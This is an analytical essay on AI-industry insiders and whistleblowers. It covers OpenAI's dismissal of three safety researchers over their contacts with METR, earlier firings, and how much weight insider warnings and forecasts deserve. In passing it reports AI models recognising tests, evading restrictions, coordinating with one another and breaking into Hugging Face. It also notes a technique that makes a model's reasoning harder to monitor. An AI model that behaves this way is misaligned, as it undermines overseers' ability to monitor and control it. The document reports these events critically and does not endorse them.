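On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI had opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies.

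The investigators found that some of the three researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

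### What the researchers and OpenAI say

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. According to his post in The Indian Express (2026), the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and he received no details and nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

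Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. It didn't, and the executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

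On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that they had not leaked to The Information and did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also complained of rumours about a board-level memo, which nobody had raised with them. They asked OpenAI to avoid making its models harder to monitor, write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors.

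OpenAI answered the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it agreed that companies needed to commit to keeping models monitorable. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct.

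Later in October, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, which largely contradicts the reason Wang says she heard. OpenAI may object to something Wang did with what she read, or to something else, but it has not said what. Wang denies sharing the contents with anyone.

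Neither side disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR or that he used Signal for some of those conversations. They disagree about whether the three shared confidential information, whether the rules at the time allowed what they did, and why OpenAI fired them. The three say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR inquiry while the work was under way. If so, Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them in August and still have broken the version managers had in mind in September. Much of Balesni's case depends on whether permission to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal also covered sending him a copy.

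OpenAI could settle part of this dispute by releasing its written policies from August and the document that Balesni shared. The rest may be impossible to settle. If the Signal messages are gone, they can't help OpenAI prove a leak or Korbak prove that he was careful. He calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is fair, but OpenAI can reasonably want a record of what employees tell outsiders about its secrets.

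OpenAI's silence doesn't prove that it invented a pretext. Describing a leaked secret might reveal it, and publicly accusing a named person risks a defamation suit. The company also had reason to worry about spies. According to The Free Press Journal, the authorities had arrested a man only weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had also signed the pacing petition, so the company evidently did not fire everyone who disagreed with it.

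However, OpenAI has given the three dismissed researchers few specifics to respond to. An employer can privately tell a dismissed employee which document they shared or which email they misused without revealing anything new. Balesni has suggested an explanation between retaliation and a serious leak. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him half-wishing that it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

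### What followed

METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It has since hired Greenblatt, and both METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to cut METR off. Later in October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said it could share findings, but that OpenAI had redacted some of them.

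Politicians reacted more strongly. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on the day of the first reports that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). He led the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, in which lawmakers asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise from Altman not to fire employees who share safety information.

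It is doubtful that the three dismissed employees count as whistleblowers, at least legally. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that such disclosures probably shouldn't have legal protection. He added that this did not make the dismissals right. The employees would also reject part of the label, because they say they disclosed nothing confidential.

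On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritises growth and rapid model development" over safety (Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). Neither is an employment claim, so the court may never consider the dismissals. But lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which could show how executives treated internal warnings.

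### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks after an internal investigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as CEO. Izmailov has said much less in public than Aschenbrenner about what happened.

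Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI told him when it fired him that the memo was a major reason. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he thought the company had already made public.

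OpenAI said it appreciated the security concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, and that those concerns had not led to his departure. Reading the brainstorming document would be enough to judge how sensitive it was, but judging OpenAI's motive would require further evidence, such as its notes from the investigation and its treatment of other employees who had shared similar drafts.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*) points out that because OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly why it fired him, he was able to contest the reasons, which made OpenAI look worse. A company that learned from this might explain less next time.

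OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults, and doubted that the company could keep the material away from teenagers or block content that exploited children. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

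The date of the colleague's complaint would help show whether Beiermeister faced retaliation. If he complained before she objected to the erotica plan, retaliation is less likely, though managers could still have taken his complaint more seriously because she had annoyed them.

| Person | Not in dispute | In dispute | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | He shared a document with three outside researchers | Whether it was confidential, and whether OpenAI was punishing his security memo | The document and OpenAI's notes on the dismissal |
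| Ryan Beiermeister | She opposed the erotica plan, and OpenAI fired her | Whether she discriminated against a colleague | The complaint, its date and the witnesses' statements |
| Tomek Korbak | He was a contact for METR and used Signal | Whether he shared secrets or broke the rules then in force | The policies for the METR inquiry and any surviving messages |
| Mikita Balesni | He discussed monitoring with an outside researcher | Whether he shared secrets or exceeded his authorisation | The authorisation and the proposal he shared |
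| Jasmine Wang | She had access to an executive's email | What she did that broke OpenAI's rules | Email logs and the investigation's findings |

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding or directing other opponents.

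Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. That October, he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case to intimidate the bill's supporters.

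Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's brief supporting Musk raised fair questions about who was behind the group. Encode said that Musk had not funded it. Litigants often subpoena outsiders, and a question about Musk's money was relevant to the case, but it is much less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. Former employees had particular reason to worry, because OpenAI's lawyers could obtain their private conversations with campaigners.

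Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, publicly criticised the company's subpoenas. He began his post "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and wrote that they didn't "seem great". OpenAI did not fire him. It disbanded his team four months after the post and gave him a new title, but no public evidence connects the change to his criticism.

### Cases at other companies

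In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. These were Google's largest known dismissals over an AI-related protest, and they did not involve leaks or safety tests. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disrupting its offices. The protesters' group said some had only been watching, and workers complained to the federal labour board. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name while he worked there.

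Benjamin De Kraker said in February 2025 that xAI had ordered him to delete a post or lose his job. In the post, he had ranked AI models by coding ability and placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 behind some of OpenAI's models. He said xAI considered the post a disclosure of confidential information. He thought it was obviously an opinion, since Elon Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public, and he resigned.

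Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He said Meta had fired him for reporting that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Baig's complaint was about a messaging service, but it is hard for outsiders to judge for the same reason as Beiermeister's, because the employer gives a personal reason for the dismissal and they can't see the personnel file.

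Anthropic's best-known critics left voluntarily. While leading research teams at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. This suggests Anthropic tolerates alarming predictions about AI, which its chief executive also makes. It doesn't show how the company would treat someone it suspected of passing model designs to an outsider.

### Why OpenAI appears so often

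OpenAI's critics are often in the news partly because ChatGPT made the company famous. Reporters follow it closely, and a dismissal there is a bigger story than one at a less familiar company. OpenAI also employs many of the people who might become critics. About 28 per cent of the people who signed the pacing petition (394 of roughly 1,390) were OpenAI employees.

OpenAI has also given its staff unusual freedom to speak. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so. Companies that block such posts from the start have fewer public disputes, so they look calmer.

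OpenAI's conduct, along with its size and fame, helps explain its prominence in these disputes. Its old exit agreements were far harsher than its competitors', and it has more than once accused safety staff of serious misconduct and declined to give details. Girish Sastry, a former employee quoted by thezvi, complained that the company offers vague explanations and waits for people to forget. Nobody can say whether OpenAI punishes critics more often than its competitors do, because that would require knowing how many employees at each company raised concerns and what happened to them afterwards. Counting dismissals alone would make Google look worst.

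### Do dismissals deter other staff?

Most of the direct evidence comes from the people OpenAI fired. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". They may well be right, but they have an interest in showing that their dismissals did damage, and the colleagues they describe are anonymous.

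Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI employees had said nothing about the dismissals, although former employees had said a lot. Current staff may have been afraid to speak, but they might also have known something that made them side with the company, or been told not to discuss a personnel matter.

Earlier episodes also leave it unclear how much employees fear retaliation for speaking out. Two months after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the four people still working at OpenAI who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, and in 2025 Achiam thought that one critical post might end his career. Yet hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition in 2026. Signing a petition with 394 colleagues is much safer than talking privately with an evaluator, so the same person could easily do the first and avoid the second.

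The October dismissals may have taught staff who want to keep their jobs that they can post pessimistic views on X but should say as little as possible to METR. All three researchers had publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development, apparently without trouble, but OpenAI questioned them about their private contact with an outsider. Discouraging staff from talking to METR would harm safety more than discouraging public posts, because embedded evaluators depend on staff to tell them which of thousands of records to read.

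Dismissed employees also normally lose any equity that has not yet vested. Dismissal does not always end a career, however. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that manages more than a billion dollars, though few researchers could expect to do the same.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. OpenAI could publish the number of safety concerns that staff raised in the three months before and after 1 October. A drop from 60 to 20, say, would be worrying unless the company could point to another cause, such as its pause in training. METR could also report whether OpenAI's employees have become less willing to talk to it, if its agreement with the company allows this.

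## How much should insiders' warnings be trusted?

Outsiders usually can't check an insider's warning about an AI company, and the company may refuse to release the records that would settle it, so they have to decide how far to believe the insider. That depends a lot on whether the insider is reporting facts they witnessed, judging how an institution behaves or predicting what will happen, because working inside a company helps much more with some of these than with others.

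A single statement often mixes observation, judgement and forecast. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told senators about weak access controls at OpenAI, where he had worked for three years and could have seen the problem himself. He also doubted that OpenAI would be ready for AGI in time, which was a judgement about the company, and thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, which was a forecast.

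Inside access helps most with facts, such as which files an engineer's account can open. It helps less with judgements, because an employee usually sees one part of a company and knows little about its rivals. A researcher whose manager refuses her request for computing power may not know who got it instead, or why. Access helps least with forecasts. An insider may see results a few months before outsiders do, but the arrival of AGI also depends on rival companies, power stations, laws and discoveries that nobody has made yet.

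### What one warning adds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious safety failing that outsiders can't see. An insider speaks up at half of the failing companies and at a tenth of the sound ones, which produces 50 warnings from failing companies and 90 from sound ones. Most of the warnings are false alarms, but someone who hears one and knows nothing else should still raise their estimate of the chance of a serious failing from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent (50 in 140).

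Suppose a second insider at each company decides independently whether to warn, with the same chances. Both would speak up at 25 of the failing companies and nine of the sound ones, so when both warn, the chance of a real failing is 25 in 34, or about 74 per cent. But if the second insider just repeats what the first one posted, whether or not the failing is real, the chance stays at 36 per cent.

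Most real warnings are only partly independent of each other. Two colleagues who both saw a test stop early can confirm that it stopped, but they may have persuaded each other that this was dangerous. If the second warning were only one and a half times as likely when the failing was real as when it was not, it would raise the chance that the failing was real from 36 to about 45 per cent. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wrote their letter together after working on related problems at OpenAI, so it should count for less than three separate warnings. Evan Hubinger's agreement with Jacob Coxon probably adds more, because Hubinger could draw on his own alignment research at Anthropic, though he was responding to Coxon's post.

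Nobody has measured these chances for AI companies. For comparison, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that about 10 per cent of large American listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The factor of five is harder to defend, and most objections to insider critics are reasons to think it should be lower.

### Who chooses to speak

Platformer pointed out in June 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. The Right to Warn signatories were self-selected, and any large company has some unhappy staff.

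A public warning from one insider can be weak evidence when a company has many employees, because someone may well complain even if the company is sound. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of publicly warning about a sound company in a given year, and is five times as likely to warn about a failing one. At least one person would then speak up at 63 per cent of sound companies and 99 per cent of failing ones. If the chance of a serious failing was 10 per cent to begin with, learning that somebody had complained would raise it only to about 15 per cent.

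The number of critics is more informative, since a sound company of this size would average one a year and a failing company five. Silence would be more informative still, because a failing company whose staff felt free to speak would almost never get through a year without a warning. OpenAI's old exit agreements therefore deprived outsiders of useful evidence even when employees had nothing bad to report.

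Surveys reduce the problem of self-selection, because people can answer one without resigning or organising a letter. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of the 2,778 respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and many respondents had never worked at a frontier developer. Still, the concern extends beyond people who have fallen out with an employer.

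### Shared circles and money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, objects that a few wealthy donors pay for much of the campaign warning that AI could cause human extinction. She links these donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI a top priority, and some prominent critics come from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism chapter and worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before he joined OpenAI.

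People who share friends and funders also tend to share arguments, so ten warnings from one circle may amount to two or three independent ones. This is a reason to give them less combined weight, but it doesn't make them false. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder of AI safety work, has funded critics of AI developers, but it also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Agreement between people who otherwise disagree deserves more weight. Aschenbrenner takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, while the investor Marc Andreessen does not, and in 2023 dismissed professional AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers". Yet both thought the labs' security was terrible. Aschenbrenner's essay on security quotes Andreessen as assuming that Chinese spies had already penetrated every American AI lab. Andreessen offered no proof, so even this agreement adds only a little.

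His complaint about money fits some critics better than others. Aschenbrenner named his investment fund after his essay and bet heavily on AI infrastructure. The fund managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026, then reportedly lost about $35 billion that month. He stood to profit if other investors believed his forecasts, but he had published them before he started the fund, and his bets suggest he believed them himself. The losses came from borrowing and falling share prices, so they are little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

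Other critics expected speaking out to cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, and engineers who leave Anthropic give up very high pay, though a new job will replace some of it. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Resigning can also raise a critic's standing, by bringing interviews, a book deal or the leadership of a new organisation.

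Employees who stay have interests as well. Someone with $10 million in company shares has a strong incentive to believe the risks are manageable, so outsiders should discount reassurances from current staff in the same way.

### Old knowledge and untestable claims

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and companies can say they have since fixed the problem. Saunders expected this reply and told senators that OpenAI "will say that they are improving". A company can change details such as its access controls in an afternoon, but the commercial pressure that led it to neglect them may last for years. Warnings are easier to trust if critics say when they last saw the evidence, and if somebody still inside can confirm that little has changed.

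The vagueness of some warnings is a bigger problem. Sreenivasan (2026) argued in *Is it Already too Late for the AI Whistleblowers?* that "mid-level resignations and lightweight whistleblowing" don't deserve much weight. By his standard, a whistleblower tells Congress that a company is misleading consumers or covering up harm, and Mrinank Sharma's letter about a world in peril fell far short of that. A troubled employee might write such a letter at a sound company almost as readily as at a failing one, so it should barely change anyone's mind about the company. Saunders comes much closer to Sreenivasan's standard.

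Critics called the extinction warnings of September and October 2026 unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, Financial Express reported. Survival would indeed be weak evidence against such warnings. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent, an optimist puts it at 1 per cent, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the observer's confidence in the pessimist should fall only from 50 to about 48 per cent. But the optimist's estimate is equally hard to test, so the difficulty of testing is no reason to prefer it.

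People can check the claims that lead up to an extinction forecast. Someone who expects AI to escape human control should also expect models to recognise tests, evade restrictions and coordinate with one another, and all of these have since happened. This makes the forecast more credible but doesn't show that the last step, from misbehaviour to extinction, is likely. In 2024 Platformer called the hypotheses in Aschenbrenner's essay untestable "for now", but some of his predictions can now be tested.

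### Whistleblowers in other industries

Research on corporate fraud gives better evidence about how useful insiders are in general. In a 2010 paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

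The study began with frauds that had come to light, so it shows how often employees reveal a fraud but not how often their allegations are correct. In the example of 1,000 companies, insiders warned about 50 of the 100 failing companies, but only 50 of their 140 warnings were correct.

In its campaign, AIWI cites Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of internal reports. The study used records from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for other firms. In a 2018 summary, Stubben and Welch reported that companies with considerably more reports than average (one standard deviation more) tended to have about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and to pay about 20 per cent less in settlements over three years.

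Employers appear to confirm somewhat over 40 per cent of the reports they investigate, according to NAVEX's recent annual figures. The employers do the investigating, and some reports they reject may be true. Stubben and Welch also found that managers confirmed secondhand reports more often than firsthand ones. This suggests that direct witnesses are not always the best source, although many firsthand reports may be personal disputes that are hard to prove either way.

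These studies are a reasonable guide to judging claims such as "the company cut this test short", because investigators can look for records of the test. They are much less useful for judging claims about AI systems that don't exist yet.

### How ten claims turned out

The table scores ten claims by four well-known former insiders. Each claim could be at least partly checked against later events or public records. A different choice of people could produce a much better or worse record.

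| Claim | Kind | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: a year-by-year story of AI progress | Forecast | A grader judged 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 correct and seven wrong | Mostly right |
| Kokotajlo, 2024: some staff believed Microsoft had released GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing | Fact, partly secondhand | Microsoft denied it, then reversed its denial | Right |
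| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025: the pace of AI progress during 2025 | Forecast | Progress reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace | Partly right |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AI labs could not withstand state-backed hackers | Judgement | Assessments reported in December 2026 still say so, and Anthropic admits gaps | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within two years | Forecast | No public proof of such a leak | Unsettled |
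| Aschenbrenner, 2024: open models would fall far behind | Forecast | They were three to six months behind in mid-2026, by one estimate | Wrong |
| Saunders, 2024: hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models | Fact | OpenAI has published no records that would settle it | Unsettled |
| Saunders, 2024: OpenAI's new model had reached gold-medal level in a programming contest | Fact, from a public announcement | True only under relaxed rules | Partly right |
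| Saunders, 2024: AGI was plausible within three years | Forecast | Not due until September 2027 | Unsettled |
| Blake Lemoine, 2022: a Google chatbot was sentient | Judgement | No good evidence has emerged | Wrong, as far as anyone can tell |

Of the ten claims, three were right or mostly right, two were partly right, two were wrong and three remain unsettled. Ten claims are too few to show whether insiders' factual claims are more reliable than their forecasts. Two of the three factual claims are only partly right or unsettled, so inside access does not guarantee accuracy.

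Kokotajlo published his best-known forecast, the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so it did not rely on inside access. Collier (2026) reviewed the forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted AI assistants and teams of AI agents that check one another's work, but wrongly expected far more AI propaganda, faster construction of chip factories and separate internets for rival political groups. He told Collier that he had made his predictions by asking what the obvious next step was, and that he got "kind of" lucky with the exact years.

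A member of an online forum, relying mostly on intuition, graded 54 per cent of Kokotajlo's predictions as fully correct. The share marked correct fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024, as one would expect of forecasts further ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, counts 33 of the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025 as full hits, or 48 per cent. Those forecasts looked only a year ahead, so Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but the two sets differ in difficulty and the review grades its own forecasts. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Kokotajlo's essay a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next forecast, so he isn't an independent judge.

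That next forecast was AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the nonprofit's own review, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that speed, something the scenario put 12 months away would take about 18 and a half months. For example, the forecasters expected the best model to score 85 per cent on a test of fixing software by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded their forecast of $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

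The forecasters graded their own predictions, but fairly strictly. They averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power; a simple average of all 15 would have given 75 per cent. They also admitted that one of their original graphs contained an error. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast.

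In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that AI labs treated security as an afterthought and were "miles away" from protecting their models' weights against foreign governments. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), such defences may stop ordinary criminals but could fail against skilled government hackers.

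Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the levels came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. This is stronger evidence, because the company had no reason to make itself look worse. Aschenbrenner also wrote that labs could barely defend themselves against amateurs, but either he exaggerated or they have improved since.

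Aschenbrenner predicted that breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Three months later, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies sent the models millions of requests and trained their own systems on the answers, a technique called distillation. Aschenbrenner had forecast the theft of weights or secret methods, and distillation can work without either. The U.S. Department of Justice announced Linwei Ding's conviction in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, but Aschenbrenner's essay had already mentioned his case. A successful theft might also stay secret, so the absence of public proof doesn't refute him.

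Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall well behind the best private ones unless the labs' secrets leaked. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which its author drafted with substantial help from Claude, marks this as his clearest error. Of his other seven major predictions, it rates three as on track, including the huge rise in investment, and four as open or too early to grade. Aschenbrenner could answer that open models kept up because secrets leaked, but the scorecard credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with real innovations of its own. That answer would also mean that no likely outcome could have counted against his prediction.

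Insiders can get public facts slightly wrong, as Saunders did when he told senators that OpenAI's o1 system had gone from failing to qualify for the programming contest to winning gold. OpenAI reported that a version of the model passed the gold-medal score when it could submit 10,000 answers per problem, but ranked around the middle of the human competitors under the contest's limit of 50. OpenAI reported a gold-medal result under contest limits the following year.

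Saunders's AGI forecast will be hard to score even in September 2027, because "plausible" is compatible with either outcome. In a remark quoted by Haggstrom, he gave a more precise estimate, saying he had seen at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. That estimate won't be proved wrong if nothing happens either.

Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations in which LaMDA, the company's chatbot, said it had feelings and feared being switched off. The conversations were real, though he had edited several sessions together. But LaMDA was trained on vast amounts of human writing and would probably have given similar answers whether or not it felt anything, so the transcript was very weak evidence of sentience. Google said its specialists had reviewed his claims and found no support for them, and it fired him in July 2022 for breaking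 its confidentiality rules. He gave up a good job for a claim that almost no expert accepted. The score is tentative because there is still no agreed test for sentience.

### Insiders who think the warnings are exaggerated

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 by writing that researchers needed some hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before worrying about controlling AI much smarter than people. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding safety rules for jet airliners. Engineers made jets safe by improving real ones, and he expected AI to become safe the same way. In his view, language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that real intelligence requires.

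LeCun's comparison of AI to a cat is weaker now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, although he can still say that they lack much of what a cat knows about the world. Some of his forecasts have also been wrong. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about two years, chatbots could routinely answer questions about such situations. He also has interests of his own, since he has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models.

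François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made a more general case against runaway self-improvement in a 2017 essay. He argued that science already improves itself, because each discovery provides tools for the next. Yet its progress stays roughly steady even as the number of scientists grows enormously, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers struggle to coordinate. He expected self-improving AI to meet the same obstacles. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI capabilities will explode overnight. But a company could run millions of copies of an AI researcher much sooner than a country could train millions of scientists, and even steady progress at that scale might be too fast for governments to keep up with.

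Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagrees with Aschenbrenner mainly about timing. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists Karpathy as expecting AGI in about a decade, compared with 2027 for Aschenbrenner. A decade would give researchers and legislators more time but would not make alignment easier to solve.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that large technology companies were promoting fears of extinction to win regulations that would hurt smaller, open competitors. That motive may explain why some executives talk about catastrophe, but it is a much weaker explanation for researchers who resign from those companies and ask for rules that could reduce the value of their own shares.

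Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out over their criticism, objected to the extinction warnings for a different reason. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors from their earlier paper replied that the letter dwelt on imagined future dangers and ignored people AI was already harming, such as underpaid workers and victims of biased systems. They wanted companies to be more open about their training data and legally responsible for what their products do.

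## How far has insider criticism changed policy?

Legislators have had to decide what to do about AI before anyone could tell which insiders were right. Since 2024, insiders have clearly influenced the wording of several bills, one of which became law. It is much harder to show that they determined whether a bill passed, because company lobbying, accidents and elections also affected those decisions.

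### How to tell whether insiders had influence

The most direct evidence is an official's statement that an insider's account was a reason for acting. Such statements can still mislead, because politicians like to mention respected people. In May 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told an audience that it was important to respond to AI inventors such as Geoffrey Hinton who wanted regulation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Four months later Newsom vetoed a bill that Hinton supported.

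An insider's proposal may also appear in a law, but this is convincing evidence of the insider's influence only if few other people wanted the same thing. Suppose former employees ask for ten changes to a bill and legislators make four of them. If consumer groups had also asked for three of those four, only the remaining one suggests that the employees in particular influenced the bill.

Timing is weaker evidence of influence, since in a busy year almost any decision comes shortly after an insider's warning. A senator might write a bill, then demand a vote on it a year later, a week after a researcher resigns. The resignation may have drawn some attention to the bill, but it can't explain why the bill exists. Timing is more useful when the other likely causes came at the wrong time to explain the decision or pushed against it.

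### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic dangers, take precautions and hire outside auditors. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the state could have fined its developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it.

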